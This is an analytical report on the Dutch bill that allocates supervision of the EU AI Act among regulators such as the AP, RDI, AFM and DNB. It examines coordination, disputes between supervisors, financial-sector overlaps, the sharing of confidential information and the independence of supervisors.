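A sector may also have more than one natural supervisor, as finance does. The Netherlands divides financial supervision by purpose. DNB watches whether institutions are financially sound, and the AFM watches how they treat customers. The AFM objects that the draft departs from this division. Under the draft, the AFM would examine the credit models of lenders it licenses, while DNB would examine those of banks. Two supervisors would thus apply the same rule on credit scoring, depending on the lender's licence.

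The AFM wants both bodies to supervise the bans and the high-risk requirements, each from its own role. It argues that the AI Act is meant to protect individuals, which is also the AFM's task. The AFM has an interest in this argument, since it is asking for a larger role. But under the draft, if a bank's model unfairly rejects applicants, the supervisor with less experience of how banks treat people would handle the case. That is hard to reconcile with a system meant to use existing expertise.

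### What the AI Act had already decided

The argument's best-supported premise is that the AI Act makes existing supervisors the default for regulated products and financial institutions. Aerdts saw no reason to depart from this default and added that keeping it avoids having several authorities supervise the same product.

The Act also limits which authorities can supervise AI in policing, migration, the courts and elections. The AP and the RDI explained that a member state must assign these areas to its data protection supervisor or to another authority that meets the conditions in the EU directive on data protection in law enforcement. The AP was the obvious candidate because it is the Dutch data protection supervisor.

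The government therefore had fewer real choices than the number ten suggests. It could decide fairly freely who would supervise education, employment, benefits, emergency services, critical infrastructure, most of biometrics, the bans and the transparency obligations. It gave all of these to the AP, apart from critical infrastructure and the special arrangements for financial institutions. Most of the decentralisation comes from the AI Act's defaults, since the government mostly centralised supervision where it could choose.

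### One body for everything else

Aerdts's remaining premise is that areas without a natural supervisor should go to one body, to prevent further fragmentation. The AP and the RDI, however, listed a sector supervisor for nearly every area in Annex III. Education has its own inspectorate, and employment has the NLA. For benefits, they named the NLA and the inspectorate for taxes, benefits and customs. For emergency services, they named the IGJ and the Inspectorate of Justice and Security, which also supervises the police and migration services. These bodies lack a mandate that resembles market surveillance.

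The case for one body is convincing for the transparency obligations. The AP and the RDI compared a single supervisor with a division along the lines of Annexes I and III. Many chatbots and image generators are not high-risk systems, so they appear in neither annex, and others serve several areas at once. A division would have created overlaps, and the government would still have had to appoint a supervisor for the many systems in neither annex. The obligations are also meant to ensure that people can trust the information they see, which is a different purpose from product safety.

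The AP and the RDI gave a different reason for how the bans should be supervised. Most of the prohibited practices are close to a high-risk use in Annex III, especially in biometrics and crime prediction. If one authority supervises both, a company near the line between high-risk and prohibited use does not also have to work out who supervises it.

The system is clearly decentralised in its number of authorities, but much less so in how it divides the areas of supervision, since the AP alone covers most of Annex III. Neither count measures workload. The AFM has about 6,600 licence holders, most of them advisers and intermediaries. It would also supervise about 340 institutions licensed by DNB for compliance with the transparency rules and some of the bans. The AFM does not know how many of them use AI that falls under the Act. For products, the AP and the RDI could not say how many companies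 each inspectorate would have to supervise.

The AP would have an even larger share of the work if the bill took effect before the high-risk requirements, which will apply no earlier than 2 December 2027. Until then, the main rules to enforce would be the bans and the transparency obligations, which the AP supervises everywhere outside finance, and the product inspectorates would have very little to do under the AI Act. "Decentralised" describes the supervision of products well, but the rest of the Dutch system is closer to a central one with exceptions for finance, infrastructure and the courts.

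Concentrating supervision makes a great deal depend on one organisation. CDA members asked how the government would ensure that the AP can handle the task alongside its existing work. Monterie (2026), in *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht*, reports that the AP's budget will fall by €3.1 million from 2026 to €56.8 million in 2027.

### The objection from the VVD

Members of the VVD, a right-wing liberal party, raised the most basic objection in the Tweede Kamer's list of questions. In their view, the letter explains the decision to spread the supervision but does not justify it. They asked for a justification and said they were worried about efficiency and uniformity. The committee's document contains only the questions, without a reply from Aerdts.

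The criticism is fair to the summary in the April letter, where the two considerations mostly list who gets which area. It is less fair to the letter's annex, where Aerdts gives reasons such as avoiding duplicate supervision of products and avoiding new mandates for inspectorates that do not fit the work. But Aerdts does not compare ten supervisors with one, and the letter contains no estimate of what a single authority would cost, how long it would take to set up or what it would do better.

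The 2024 advice does not fill this gap. Both of its options for Annex III relied on existing bodies rather than a new AI agency, and it took the product supervisors as given. The advisers were also candidates for the work. The AP recommended itself for most of Annex III, and both bodies recommended that they coordinate the whole system. This need not have distorted the outcome, since the council in which the inspectorates work together approved the advice, but a group of supervisors was unlikely to recommend giving the work to someone else.

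The AI Act provides part of the missing justification. Its default is to use existing supervisors for products and finance, and the government would have had to justify departing from that to create a single authority. A more realistic alternative was a new agency covering only the areas now intended for the AP. The relevant comparison is therefore between the AP and that agency, and the usual arguments about sector expertise have little bearing on it.

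The AP already has a department that coordinates algorithm supervision, knows the risks that algorithms pose to fundamental rights, and supervises IT companies under the GDPR. A new agency would have to acquire all this. However, the AP and the RDI acknowledged that the AI Act follows the methods of product safety, which differ from those of privacy supervision, so the AP would have to organise the new task separately. A new agency could use product safety methods from the start. The AP looks like the quicker choice, which matters a lot because obligations are already in force. The government has not publicly examined whether it is also the better choice in the long run.

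### Where the bill departs from the advice

Aerdts told the House that the cabinet had "largely" adopted the supervisors' advice but did not list the exceptions. Members of the PRO party asked for a list. The advice and the bill compare as follows.

| Subject | Advice of 2024 | Bill of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated products | The five existing supervisors | The same five |
| AI that spans several product fields | RDI takes up the case and receives the power to do so | RDI coordinates and supports, without a general power to take over |
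| Critical infrastructure | RDI or ILT, depending on the domain | The same, with the division left to a regulation |
| Credit scoring and insurance | AFM and DNB, with AP outside financial services | The same three, with the division left to a regulation |
| Courts | AP | Procurator general and president of the Council of State's judicial division |
| Other areas of Annex III | AP | AP |
| Prohibited practices | AP, with AFM for manipulation and exploitation by financial institutions | AP, AFM and DNB |
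| Transparency obligations | AP, with AFM and DNB for financial institutions | AP and AFM |
| Cooperation | A legal basis for one agreement among all the supervisors involved | Compulsory protocol among the designated authorities, with separate protocols for fundamental-rights authorities |
| Preparation for the European AI Board | A national secretariat with a basis in law | A general task of contributing to consistent application in the EU |

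"Largely" is a reasonable summary of this table. The advice was more specific than the bill on critical infrastructure. In the advice, the ILT was expected to supervise road traffic and water in most cases, and the RDI was expected to supervise digital infrastructure, gas, heating and electricity. The minister could copy that division into the regulation that still has to follow.

The government departed most visibly from the proposal by the AP and the RDI on supervision of the courts. They had proposed the AP as supervisor, but noted that the AI Act forbids supervision that affects the independence of judges, and that someone still had to work out what this meant in practice. The government decided to keep the supervision within the judicial system.

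In finance, the bill's departures from the supervisors' advice are harder to explain, because the bill also differs from the April letter that Aerdts published on the same day. The letter follows the advice that the AFM alone should enforce the bans on manipulation and exploitation at financial institutions, and that DNB should share enforcement of the transparency obligations. The bill instead gives DNB a role in enforcing the bans and none in transparency. The AFM, which based its assessment on the bill, expects to be the only supervisor of transparency at banks, insurers and pension funds, and to share enforcement of the ban on certain forms of crime prediction with DNB. The letter may reflect an earlier draft. For now, the bill is the better guide to which supervisor will check a bank's chatbot.

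The change to cooperation has attracted less attention but may matter more. The AP and the RDI gave the example of a system that almost every secondary school uses to assess pupils. If the system turns out to discriminate, the market surveillance authority can order the maker to recall and repair it. Schools may then suddenly have no way of assessing their pupils, so the authority needs to coordinate with the education inspectorate before it acts.

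The AP and the RDI wanted a firm legal basis for agreements with inspectorates that have no formal role under the AI Act. They warned that the existing EU rules on market surveillance would offer little support for such agreements. Article 5.1 of the bill makes a cooperation protocol compulsory only for the designated authorities, which do not include the education inspectorate. Article 5.2 allows the AP and such an inspectorate to exchange information if a ministerial regulation names both, but it does not require them to make an agreement. Aerdts writes only that such agreements are an obvious step.

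The advice justified having the AP supervise AI in schools and workplaces on the understanding that it would work closely with the inspectorates that know them. The bill adopts this allocation but leaves much of the cooperation voluntary. This matters if the AP and the education inspectorate do not work well together, because the AP could withdraw a system from every school in the country with no duty under the bill to consult the inspectorate, which knows how schools would manage without it.

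The government went further than its advisers on one point, the separation of the AP's AI work from its privacy work. The AP had said it wanted to keep the two recognisably separate. Article 6.1 prescribes how, including by requiring a board member for AI. The AP cannot take a decision in this field without that member's vote.

### Spain, Germany and Ireland

Members of the liberal party D66 asked how the Dutch design compares with those of other member states. Spain, Germany and Ireland seem to have chosen three different approaches. Spain founded a dedicated agency for AI supervision, AESIA, in 2023. In Germany, the digital ministry's 2025 draft law gave the central role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecoms, energy, post and railways. Ireland chose a distributed model, naming fifteen authorities in September 2025 and planning a central AI office to coordinate them.

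The Spanish and German plans also relied on existing supervisors, so they differ less from the Dutch plan than they first appear to. The Spanish government's draft law of March 2025 assigned supervision of credit scoring to the Bank of Spain and of border control to the data protection agency, rather than to AESIA. The German draft left regulated products to their existing authorities and financial services to the financial supervisor BaFin. Both governments had to start from the same defaults in the AI Act as the Dutch.

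The countries differ mainly in who supervises the remaining areas. Spain prefers a new agency, Germany a network regulator and the Netherlands a privacy regulator. In that respect the Dutch plan resembles the German one more than the Irish, even though its ten authorities are closer in number to Ireland's fifteen than to Germany's one. The choice of body probably affects what supervisors emphasise. A privacy regulator has experience with fundamental rights, and a network regulator with technical markets and large companies.

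No results are available yet to show which choice works best. The high-risk requirements account for most of the areas that these countries divide differently, and they do not apply anywhere in the EU before December 2027, so no national authority has been able to enforce them.

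## How ten supervisors are meant to apply one law in the same way

Many lenders use a statistical formula much older than today's AI to decide on loans. Whether such a formula counts as an "AI system" depends on how one reads the definition in the AI Act. Under the Dutch bill, the central bank DNB would probably decide this for banks, and the conduct authority AFM for the lenders it licenses. If DNB counted the formula as an AI system and the AFM did not, banks would have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems while competing lenders would not.

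The EU (2024) adopted the AI Act partly to give companies the same obligations throughout the internal market. Two Dutch supervisors who read the Act differently undermine that aim as much as two countries that do. Chapter 5 of the bill addresses this problem through coordination between supervisors.

### Coordination without authority over others

Article 5.4 of the Dutch government's bill makes the AP and the minister of economic affairs responsible for coordinating supervision nationally. In practice the RDI would do the minister's share. The two also have to contribute to consistent application of the Act within the EU and help the other supervisors acquire knowledge and technical facilities.

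The bill does not define coordination, but judging by these tasks, it means bringing the supervisors together, proposing a common approach and offering help. The bill gives the AP and the RDI no authority over the other supervisors, such as a power to give them instructions, overturn their decisions or take over their cases. For example, if the AFM decided that a lender's chatbot identified itself clearly enough as a machine, the AP could object and share its own analysis, but the AFM's decision would stand.

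A reasonable argument for this restraint is that a coordinator with the power to make final decisions would have to judge lifts, medical scanners and credit models, which the government left with other supervisors because they know those fields. The drawback is that applying the law uniformly depends on persuading those supervisors.

The AP and the RDI have no authority over each other either. Article 5.4(3) requires them to work together "closely and effectively" and to record their agreements in a protocol of their own. The minister can add rules by regulation, but only on the shared knowledge and facilities, so these rules cannot give the coordinators the power to settle disagreements.

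### What the supervisors must agree on

Article 5.1 requires all the national competent authorities (the AI Act's collective name for market surveillance and notifying authorities) to make agreements with one another for efficient and effective supervision. They must set these out in a cooperation protocol and publish it in the Staatscourant, so that companies can read it too.

Dutch regulators are familiar with cooperation protocols. The consumer authority (ACM) and the data protection authority (AP), for example, published their *Samenwerkingsprotocol tussen Autoriteit Consument en Markt en Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* in January 2025. The AI protocol, however, needs the consent of at least ten parties rather than two, and the bill has no procedure to follow if one refuses. The bill also sets no deadline, so the law could take effect before the protocol exists.

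Article 5.1(3) of the bill requires the protocol to cover only one subject. The authorities must agree to interpret the Act's terms as uniformly as possible. "AI system" is one of those terms, so this would cover whether the lender's formula counts as one. The requirement does not cover how strictly a supervisor enforces the rules. DNB and the AFM could agree that a formula is an AI system and that its owner has broken the Act, and still respond differently, one with a warning and the other with a fine.

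The two court supervisors must also take part, because Article 2.5 exempts them from the ordinary enforcement powers but not from chapter 5. The procurator general would therefore have to discuss with the AP what "high-risk" means. It is less clear whether the NVWA and the NLA must take part. Article 2.3 and four of the five amended product laws give supervisors the status of national competent authority, but the amended Commodities Act does not. On a strict reading, these two supervisors of toys and lifts therefore have no duty to join the protocol, which is presumably an oversight.

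Supervisors also need to share what they find. Article 5.1(2) allows but does not require the national competent authorities to give each other information from their work on the AI Act if the sender or recipient needs it for a task under the Act. For example, if the AP discovers that a vendor's recruitment software and its credit software have the same fault, it can choose whether to warn DNB.

Article 5.2, on exchanges with bodies outside the group, is narrower. A market surveillance authority may pass information to another supervisor or to criminal investigators who need it for a legal task connected with AI, once a ministerial regulation has named both sides. Other supervisors may send information back, but the article does not provide for criminal investigators to do so. If the police found a prohibited AI system during a fraud case, they would need a different legal basis to tell the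 AP.

### The contact point

Article 2.3(2) formally makes the minister the contact point, but the RDI would run it. According to the April letter, published by the Tweede Kamer, anyone with questions about the supervision can ask the contact point.

A rejected job applicant who suspects the employer's software was at fault could write to the RDI, which would pass the letter on to the AP. Dutch administrative law already requires public bodies to forward letters that clearly belong to another body, so this should work when the right supervisor is obvious. It is less clear what happens when the RDI's choice of supervisor is disputed, because the bill does not require the supervisor it chooses to accept the case or protect a company that relied on the RDI's answer.

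The AFM expects to set up its own channel, in addition to the contact point, for financial firms to report serious incidents with high-risk systems. A lender would therefore ask the RDI who its supervisor is, but report a serious incident with its credit model to the AFM. This is workable as long as the RDI directs firms to the right supervisor.

### When two supervisors disagree

Members of several parties noticed that the plan relies heavily on goodwill. In the Tweede Kamer's list of written questions, D66 asked which instruments the AP and the RDI would get to promote a uniform approach, and whether they could draw up joint enforcement frameworks, guidelines on interpretation or supervisory agendas. The CDA asked how the government would prevent fragmentation and differences in interpretation or enforcement, and how sector supervisors and the AP would cooperate where fundamental rights,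 product safety and sector rules overlap.

The most pointed questions came from JA21, whose members asked how the AP and the RDI could compel coordination and how supervisors would resolve disputes over overlapping responsibilities.

The text of the bill answers some of these questions even without replies from Aerdts. The supervisors will make agreements with each other, as D66 asked, and nothing prevents the AP and the RDI from drafting joint guidelines. But the bill does not make such guidelines binding on the other supervisors. It gives the coordinators no power to compel them and appoints nobody to settle disputes.

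Ministers come closest to having such a role. Under Article 6.2(3), the minister of economic affairs may issue policy rules on how the AP applies chapters 4 and 5, after consulting the minister of justice and security. Article 6.3 gives the finance minister a similar power over the AFM and DNB, if the minister of economic affairs agrees. The ministers could use these powers to require, for instance, that supervisors bring an unresolved disagreement to the coordinators within a month.

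These policy rules could improve the procedure but could do little to decide the outcome. They cannot cover chapters 2 and 3 of the bill, which determine who is responsible and what the supervisors may do. Two ministers would have to issue matching rules to address a dispute between the AP and DNB. Article 6.2(4) prohibits policy rules for the AP's work on the police, migration and elections, because the AI Act requires particular independence there.

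The bill addresses overlap between supervisors in one place, the rules on the regulatory sandbox. If more than one supervisor is responsible for a system that a developer wants to enter into the sandbox, Article 4.1(3) lets any of them admit it after informing the others. The minister can also decide by regulation where the developer has to apply. The bill has no comparable rule for investigations, where a disagreement would matter more.

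Outside the bill, the courts can settle disputes. A company that receives a fine can argue before an administrative court that the wrong supervisor imposed it or misread the Act, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means. But this takes years and depends on somebody going to court, which the lender has no reason to do if its supervisor decides that its formula is not AI. The Commission's guidelines can settle some questions beforehand, although the AFM noted in June that guidance on the overlap between the AI Act and financial law did not yet exist.

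Two supervisors may also each expect the other to take a case. With scarce staff and a new law, this seems at least as likely as both claiming it. Here too, no one could order either of them to begin. PRO members asked how the government would prevent such hesitation where supervisors' responsibilities meet.

### Three supervisors for the financial sector

In finance, the uncertainty begins with the division of tasks. The April letter and the bill divide them differently, and the AFM gave a third version in its assessment of 11 June, where it described what it expected to do under the bill.

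| Rule, for financial firms | April letter | Article 2.2(1) of the bill | What the AFM expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on manipulation and exploitation | AFM | AP, AFM and DNB | AFM alone, also at banks |
| Other bans | AP | AP, AFM and DNB | AFM and DNB for certain forms of profiling and crime prediction |
| Credit scoring | AFM and DNB | AFM, DNB and AP | AFM for lenders it licenses, DNB for banks |
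| Pricing of life and health insurance | AFM and DNB | AFM, DNB and AP | AFM for agents who act on behalf of an insurer |
| Transparency | DNB and AFM | AP and AFM | AFM alone, also at banks |
| AI literacy | Not mentioned | AP, AFM and DNB | AFM for firms it licenses |

Article 2.2(2) of the bill leaves the exact boundaries between supervisors to a regulation by the minister of economic affairs, in agreement with the minister concerned. The regulation is to limit each supervisor to certain "categories of operators". Operator is the AI Act's term for everyone in the chain, including the company that makes a system and the one that uses it. Until the regulation exists, the bill designates all three supervisors for credit scoring without dividing the work between them. The minister would have to issue the regulation by the day the law takes effect to avoid giving three supervisors the same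 task.

The regulation cannot resolve every difference in the table, because it can only narrow what the bill assigns. It could not give DNB the share in supervising transparency promised in the letter, because Article 2.2(1)(e) leaves DNB out. It also classifies companies rather than prohibited practices, so it could hardly let the AFM enforce one ban alone and another jointly with DNB at the same bank. If the government wants either division, it should amend the bill.

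In its *Consultatiereactie* of 28 May, the Dutch Banking Association (NVB) supports the use of existing financial supervisors but says it cannot tell from the explanatory memorandum whether the AFM's role in transparency depends on the company or on the activity. On either reading, the AFM would supervise a bank's chatbot for mortgage customers. A chatbot for visitors to the bank's art collection would fall under the AFM if it is enough that the company is a bank, but under the AP if the service itself has to be financial. The phrase "categories of operators" suggests that the company is decisive, but the April letter divides credit scoring between "financial services" and "non-financial services", which suggests that the activity is.

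#### A bank and a telephone shop

Point 5(b) of Annex III covers AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness, whoever uses it. A bank and a telephone shop could both turn down the same woman because of an AI-generated credit score.

The bank's score is part of a financial service, and DNB licenses the bank. On the AFM's reading of the bill, DNB therefore checks whether the bank's system meets the high-risk requirements. If the woman applied through a chatbot, the AFM checks whether it told her she was dealing with AI. If the chatbot also pushed her towards an expensive loan by exploiting her debts, the AFM handles that too. The AFM points out that the cause of such a breach may lie in the AI system, which DNB supervises, so DNB would have to deal with the cause of a breach that the AFM had established.

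A telephone shop uses a credit score to predict whether a customer will pay her monthly bill. If the bill is for a non-financial service, the AP supervises the score. If the shop also lends her the price of the handset, it is providing a financial service and may need a licence from the AFM, which would then supervise the score instead. More sellers could be in this position, since the AFM expected to start supervising providers of short-term credit in November 2026 under new EU rules on consumer credit. Which supervisor is responsible may therefore depend on how the shop arranges the payment, even if the software is the same.

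If both companies bought the software from a specialist firm, that firm is the provider under the AI Act and has most of the duties. It may have no financial licence, in which case the AP would seem to be its supervisor, while DNB supervises the bank that uses the software. If the AP ordered the firm to withdraw the software, the bank would lose its credit model because of an authority that does not supervise its lending. The protocol would need to provide for the AP and DNB to consult each other before such an order.

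The bank and the shop need to know which market surveillance authority is theirs before the high-risk rules apply. Users of AI for credit scoring must first assess its effects on fundamental rights and send the results to that authority. Monterie (2026) reports in *AP waarschuwt* that this assessment becomes compulsory in December 2027 and that the organisations concerned should prepare now. Failing to meet this duty can lead to a fine under Article 3.7(2) of the bill.

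### The AFM's conditions

The AFM gave the finance minister a positive answer, with conditions on cooperation, confidentiality and publication, money, and a later review of the costs. It had sent its objections to the division of tasks separately on 1 June, so its answer is based on a division that it would rather change.

The AFM considers the general cooperation protocol insufficient. It wants an additional one with DNB and expects to need others with the AP, the RDI and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. Banks, insurers and pension funds will deal with both DNB and the AFM, so the two supervisors must agree on which applications fall under the Act, which of those are high-risk and what counts as a breach.

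The AFM's budget for 2025 to 2028 includes four full-time posts for the AI Act. The AFM expects to need more from 2027, but gives no number and intends to cover them within the existing budget. It cannot yet estimate the IT costs of the incident channel. Some of the work is unfamiliar, especially approving a firm's plan to test a high-risk system in real-world settings, because financial law does not work through this kind of advance approval. The AFM noted that a more central supervisor might still take over this task.

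The AFM plans to review its staffing and costs in the third quarter of 2027, in time for the new budget that starts in 2029. The high-risk requirements apply only from 2 December 2027, so when the review begins the AFM will have no experience of enforcing the rules on credit models, which are likely to take much of its time. According to the AFM, its estimate also depends heavily on how intensively the AP and the RDI take up their coordinating role.

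The AFM's assessment of "workable" is therefore cautious. The AFM foresees no legal or practical obstacle that would make the task impossible, but it does not know how large the task is.

Banks pay for the AFM and DNB through levies, and the Banking Association asks whether the advantages of sector supervision outweigh a possible rise in those levies. Yet it would also like the AFM and DNB to check the AI that banks use to recruit and manage staff, a task the bill gives to the AP. Banks would then deal with fewer supervisors, but the AFM and DNB would have more work. The association cites Article 74(6) of the AI Act in support, but that provision covers AI used by financial institutions only where the use is directly connected with their financial services, and selecting job applicants hardly qualifies.

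The association's complaint about Europe is stronger. It thinks the proposal includes too little about cooperation with the AI Office and with European supervisors such as the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank. If a bank uses the same credit model in the Netherlands and Germany, a protocol between DNB and the AFM does not help when the German supervisor reads the Act differently. The bill addresses this only by giving the coordinators a general task of contributing to consistent application in the EU.

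### Confidential information from banks

Because financial supervisors see much that banks want to keep private, Article 1:89 of the Financial Supervision Act (*Wet op het financieel toezicht*) restricts what they may do with confidential information. If DNB learned during an ordinary examination that a bank's credit model rejected nearly everyone from certain neighbourhoods, the article could prevent DNB from using that finding in a case under the AI Act.

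Article 8.8 of the bill would add an exception to that law, Article 1:93i. DNB and the AFM could then use confidential information from their financial supervision for their tasks under the bill. They could also give it to the AP if it would be useful for their own or the AP's work under the bill. In the example, DNB could open an AI Act case against the bank and tell the AP about the model, so that the AP could look for the same fault at a telephone shop. DNB would still have to follow any stricter secrecy rules in EU financial law.

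The exception only lets information pass from financial supervision to AI supervision, but the AFM also wants to use what it learns under the AI Act when it enforces financial law. If an AI investigation showed that a lender was giving people loans they could not afford, the AFM would want to act on that as a financial supervisor. It asks for the secrecy rules of the Financial Supervision Act to cover its AI work too, because the general administrative law the bill relies on is less strict. It would also like to share information with supervisors in other countries under conditions still to be set.

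Banks worry about leaks. The NVB gives the example of systems that detect money laundering and terrorist financing. Criminals who learned how such a system worked could change their behaviour to avoid detection. The concern is legitimate, and every additional recipient increases the risk. But a ban on sharing would defeat much of the purpose of chapter 5, since supervisors cannot compare their judgments of similar systems without discussing the details. Strict secrecy rules for every recipient would be a better way to protect the information and allow these comparisons than restricting sharing.

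The AFM also wants to publish more of its own decisions. The bill contains no rules on publishing warnings, measures and penalties under the AI Act, and the AFM concludes that it could not publish them. Under financial law it can warn the public, which in its experience makes supervision considerably more effective. Publication would also help make supervision more uniform, because lenders could compare the decisions of DNB and the AFM and point out differences that could otherwise go unnoticed for years.

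### One system that breaks two laws

An organisation can break both the AI Act and data protection law with one AI system. Suppose the bank trained its credit model on customers' payment data without a valid legal basis and never tested it properly for bias. The AP could investigate the use of the data under the GDPR, and DNB could investigate the inadequate testing under the AI Act. EDPB (2024), a statement by the board of European data protection authorities, warned that designating AI supervisors in areas so closely linked to data protection could cause supervision and coordination problems.

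At the telephone shop, the AP would enforce both laws. It might still run two investigations, because Article 6.1 of the bill requires it to keep its AI work separate from its other tasks. Two departments could then ask the shop for the same documents. The NVB says it is already hard to tell in which capacity the AP is acting, since it would be privacy supervisor, market surveillance authority and coordinator at once. The AP is also a fundamental-rights authority, and in that role it could ask for information about a bank through the AFM or DNB.

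The bill does not require one investigation to wait for the other, or the supervisors to combine them. Aerdts writes in the April letter that coordination should make joint investigations possible, and the protocol could provide for them. In the bank's case, Article 1:93i would let DNB share its confidential findings with the AP, but only for work under the AI bill. It would not entitle the AP to receive them for the GDPR case.

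The bill offers more protection on penalties. Article 3.7(6) requires supervisors to observe Article 99(7) of the AI Act when they impose a fine. They must therefore take into account fines that other authorities have already imposed on the company for the same infringement, or under other laws for the same conduct. If the AP had already fined the bank under the GDPR, DNB would have to consider that fine when setting its own, but it could still impose one because the bank broke two different rules.

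Whether two fines for the same conduct are lawful depends partly on how well the supervisors coordinate. In the *bpost* case of 2022, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that two authorities may punish the same conduct under different laws if clear rules make this foreseeable, the authorities coordinate their proceedings and conduct them close together in time, and the total penalty is proportionate. A bank fined twice after two uncoordinated investigations could use that judgment to challenge the fines. The AP and DNB therefore have their own interest in agreeing, before the first case, who investigates what and when they inform each other, and recording this in a protocol.

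## How independent the supervisors would be

Article 70(1) of the AI Act requires market surveillance authorities to work independently, impartially and without bias, and forbids their members from doing anything incompatible with their duties. It does not define independence or specify what the authorities must be independent of. A supervisor examining hiring software, for example, would not be independent of companies if its inspector owned shares in the vendor. It would not be independent of ministers if the minister of economic affairs, who would like AI companies to settle in the Netherlands, could ask for leniency. Nor would it be independent of its own other tasks if it spared the vendor because another of its departments needed the vendor's cooperation.

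The independence rules in the Dutch government's bill mostly concern ministers, the courts and the division of work inside the AP. The bill contains little on independence from companies, where general integrity rules for officials already apply. Article 3.9 lets supervisors charge companies for the cost of supervision, but a ministerial regulation sets the amounts, so a supervisor cannot bargain over them.

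Article 74(8) of the AI Act holds supervisors of high-risk systems in policing, migration, the courts and democratic processes to the stricter standard of the EU directive on data protection in law enforcement, which requires "complete independence". An authority's members may not take instructions from anyone, the authority chooses its own staff, and a government can dismiss a member only for serious misconduct or if the member no longer meets the conditions for the job.

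In 2010 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that some of Germany's data protection authorities lacked "complete" independence because regional governments could oversee them. The Court held that the risk of political influence was enough, even without proof of interference. Article 70(1) does not require "complete" independence, so a ministry can probably supervise the software of a power grid, but not police software, for which complete independence is required.

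### AI supervision inside the AP

The AP meets the stricter standard, but it would supervise both AI and privacy. In the April letter to the Tweede Kamer, Aerdts wrote that the AP's AI supervision should be independent of its privacy work and equal to it in rank.

Article 6.1 of the bill turns this into rules for the AP's board. One member, who may not be the chair, takes charge of the AI tasks and is the contact for the staff. The board can take a decision on those tasks only if that member votes for it. The AP would have to add these rules to its board regulations. It adopted those regulations in September 2025 with only the GDPR in mind, and they define "regulation" as the GDPR (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025). Normally a minister must approve the board regulations of a body like the AP, but Article 6.1(2) drops that requirement for the new provisions.

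The AP would also have to separate the staff who work on AI from those who do its other work. The two groups could share support services and general management. The AP's advisory council would also advise on trustworthy AI, including support for innovation.

Companies have an interest in the separation. A developer that asks the AP how to make its hiring tool comply may have to explain which personal data it used for training. It will be less open if the same official can then start a privacy case. Separate staff make such a case less likely, although Article 6.1 does not prohibit the two departments from sharing what they learn.

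The separation could also protect AI supervision when the AP divides its money and staff. In the Tweede Kamer's list of questions, members of the PRO party expected that the AP would have to choose between its tasks if it did not receive enough money. The AP's total budget is due to fall, but a board member responsible for AI can at least argue for that work when the board sets its priorities.

The main argument against separation is that the two jobs often concern the same harm. In a footnote to their 2024 advice, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) and the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur noted that the AP can already act under the GDPR when the use of personal data violates other fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination. A hiring tool that ranks women lower therefore concerns both departments, and if they work separately, each may assess only half of the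 problem.

By law the AP's board consists of a chair and two other members. The special vote lets the member for AI block a fine that both colleagues want, but not impose one that both oppose. It therefore protects AI supervision against unwanted decisions but not against neglect. The member also has only an ordinary vote on whether to prohibit a developer's data processing under the GDPR, even if the prohibition would end the AI system.

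Article 6.1 also does not provide for a vacancy or a long illness. The AP could presumably give the task to its other ordinary member temporarily, but it could take no decisions under the AI law until it did.

One can also ask whether a legislature should regulate votes inside an authority that must be completely independent. Article 6.1 makes no exception for the AP's work on the police and migration. It is a general rule in an act of parliament, which is very different from a minister's instruction in a single case, and EU law leaves it to member states to establish these authorities by law. Still, a rule on which votes count affects the outcome of individual cases more directly than a rule on departments. The case for separate staff is good, but the case for the veto is weaker, because a board member with a clear portfolio and an ordinary vote could achieve most of the same effect.

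CDA members asked Aerdts how the separate position would work in practice. Much of that depends on the AP, which writes the board regulations and decides how far its two departments may cooperate.

### What ministers may ask of the AP

The AP is an independent administrative body, a Dutch type of public authority outside any ministry's chain of command. It deals with the justice ministry for its privacy work. Article 6.2 would have it also deal with the minister of economic affairs for its AI work, and would set aside some of the special rules that now govern its relations with the government.

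Dutch law already obliges independent bodies to give the responsible minister the information they need. Article 6.2(2) lets the minister of economic affairs, after consulting the justice minister, write further rules on this duty for the AP's AI tasks. The article does not distinguish between harmless requests, such as those for the number of complaints, and less harmless ones, such as questions about an ongoing investigation into a company that the ministry of economic affairs hopes to attract.

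The minister's policy rules are not allowed to cover investigations, orders or fines. They could still have some effect on how strict the AP is, for example if the minister used them to tell it to quickly approve tests of hiring software on real applicants.

Article 6.2(4) excludes all this for the high-risk systems covered by Article 74(8) of the AI Act. A facial-recognition system for the police and one for a football stadium both fall under the AP, but the minister could issue policy rules only for the AP's handling of the stadium's system. The exclusion has a gap, because software that predicts crime from profiling alone is a prohibited practice and so not a high-risk system. On a literal reading, Article 6.2(4) does not cover it, so a policy rule could govern how the AP shares information about prohibited police software but not about high-risk police software. Article 74(8) is also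 limited to high-risk systems. The government could easily extend the exclusion to everything the AP does about the police.

The minister could also influence supervision less visibly, by changing the regulation that divides companies among the AP, the AFM and DNB. Neither parliament nor the supervisors would have to agree. If the AP were strict about the chatbots of some group of financial firms, the minister could move that group to the AFM. Nothing suggests that the government intends this. A duty to consult the supervisors first and publish their views would make such a move harder.

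Article 6.3, on the AFM and DNB, adds no comparable rules on information.

### When a ministry supervises itself

The bill names ministers instead of the RDI and the ILT, so officials of those inspectorates would decide in the minister's name. As a rule, a Dutch minister who lets officials exercise a power may instruct them on how to use it, in general or in a single case.

This becomes awkward when the system under review belongs to the government. Suppose Rijkswaterstaat, the infrastructure ministry's agency for roads and waterways, uses AI to spot broken-down cars on a motorway and close the lane. If the software is a safety component of road traffic management, it is a high-risk system under point 2 of Annex III. The minister of infrastructure would probably supervise it through the ILT. If the ILT found the software unsafe, it would have to act in the minister's name and order Rijkswaterstaat,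 an agency of the same minister, to stop using it.

The RDI's minister has a different conflict of interest, since the economic affairs ministry also promotes the digital economy. The minister would also both approve the certifiers of biometric systems and enforce the rules for them. The AI Act requires notifying authorities to avoid conflicts of interest with the certifiers, but the minister might still be reluctant to admit having approved a bad one.

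Instructions that the prime minister issued in 2015 give the national inspectorates some protection from ministers. The instructions limit what ministers may tell the inspectorates to do and bar ministers from dictating the findings of an investigation. But these are internal government rules, which a later prime minister can change without parliament. Parliament can also question a minister about an inspectorate's work far more directly than it can about the AP's. This gives some democratic control, but members of parliament can only ask about cases they have heard of.

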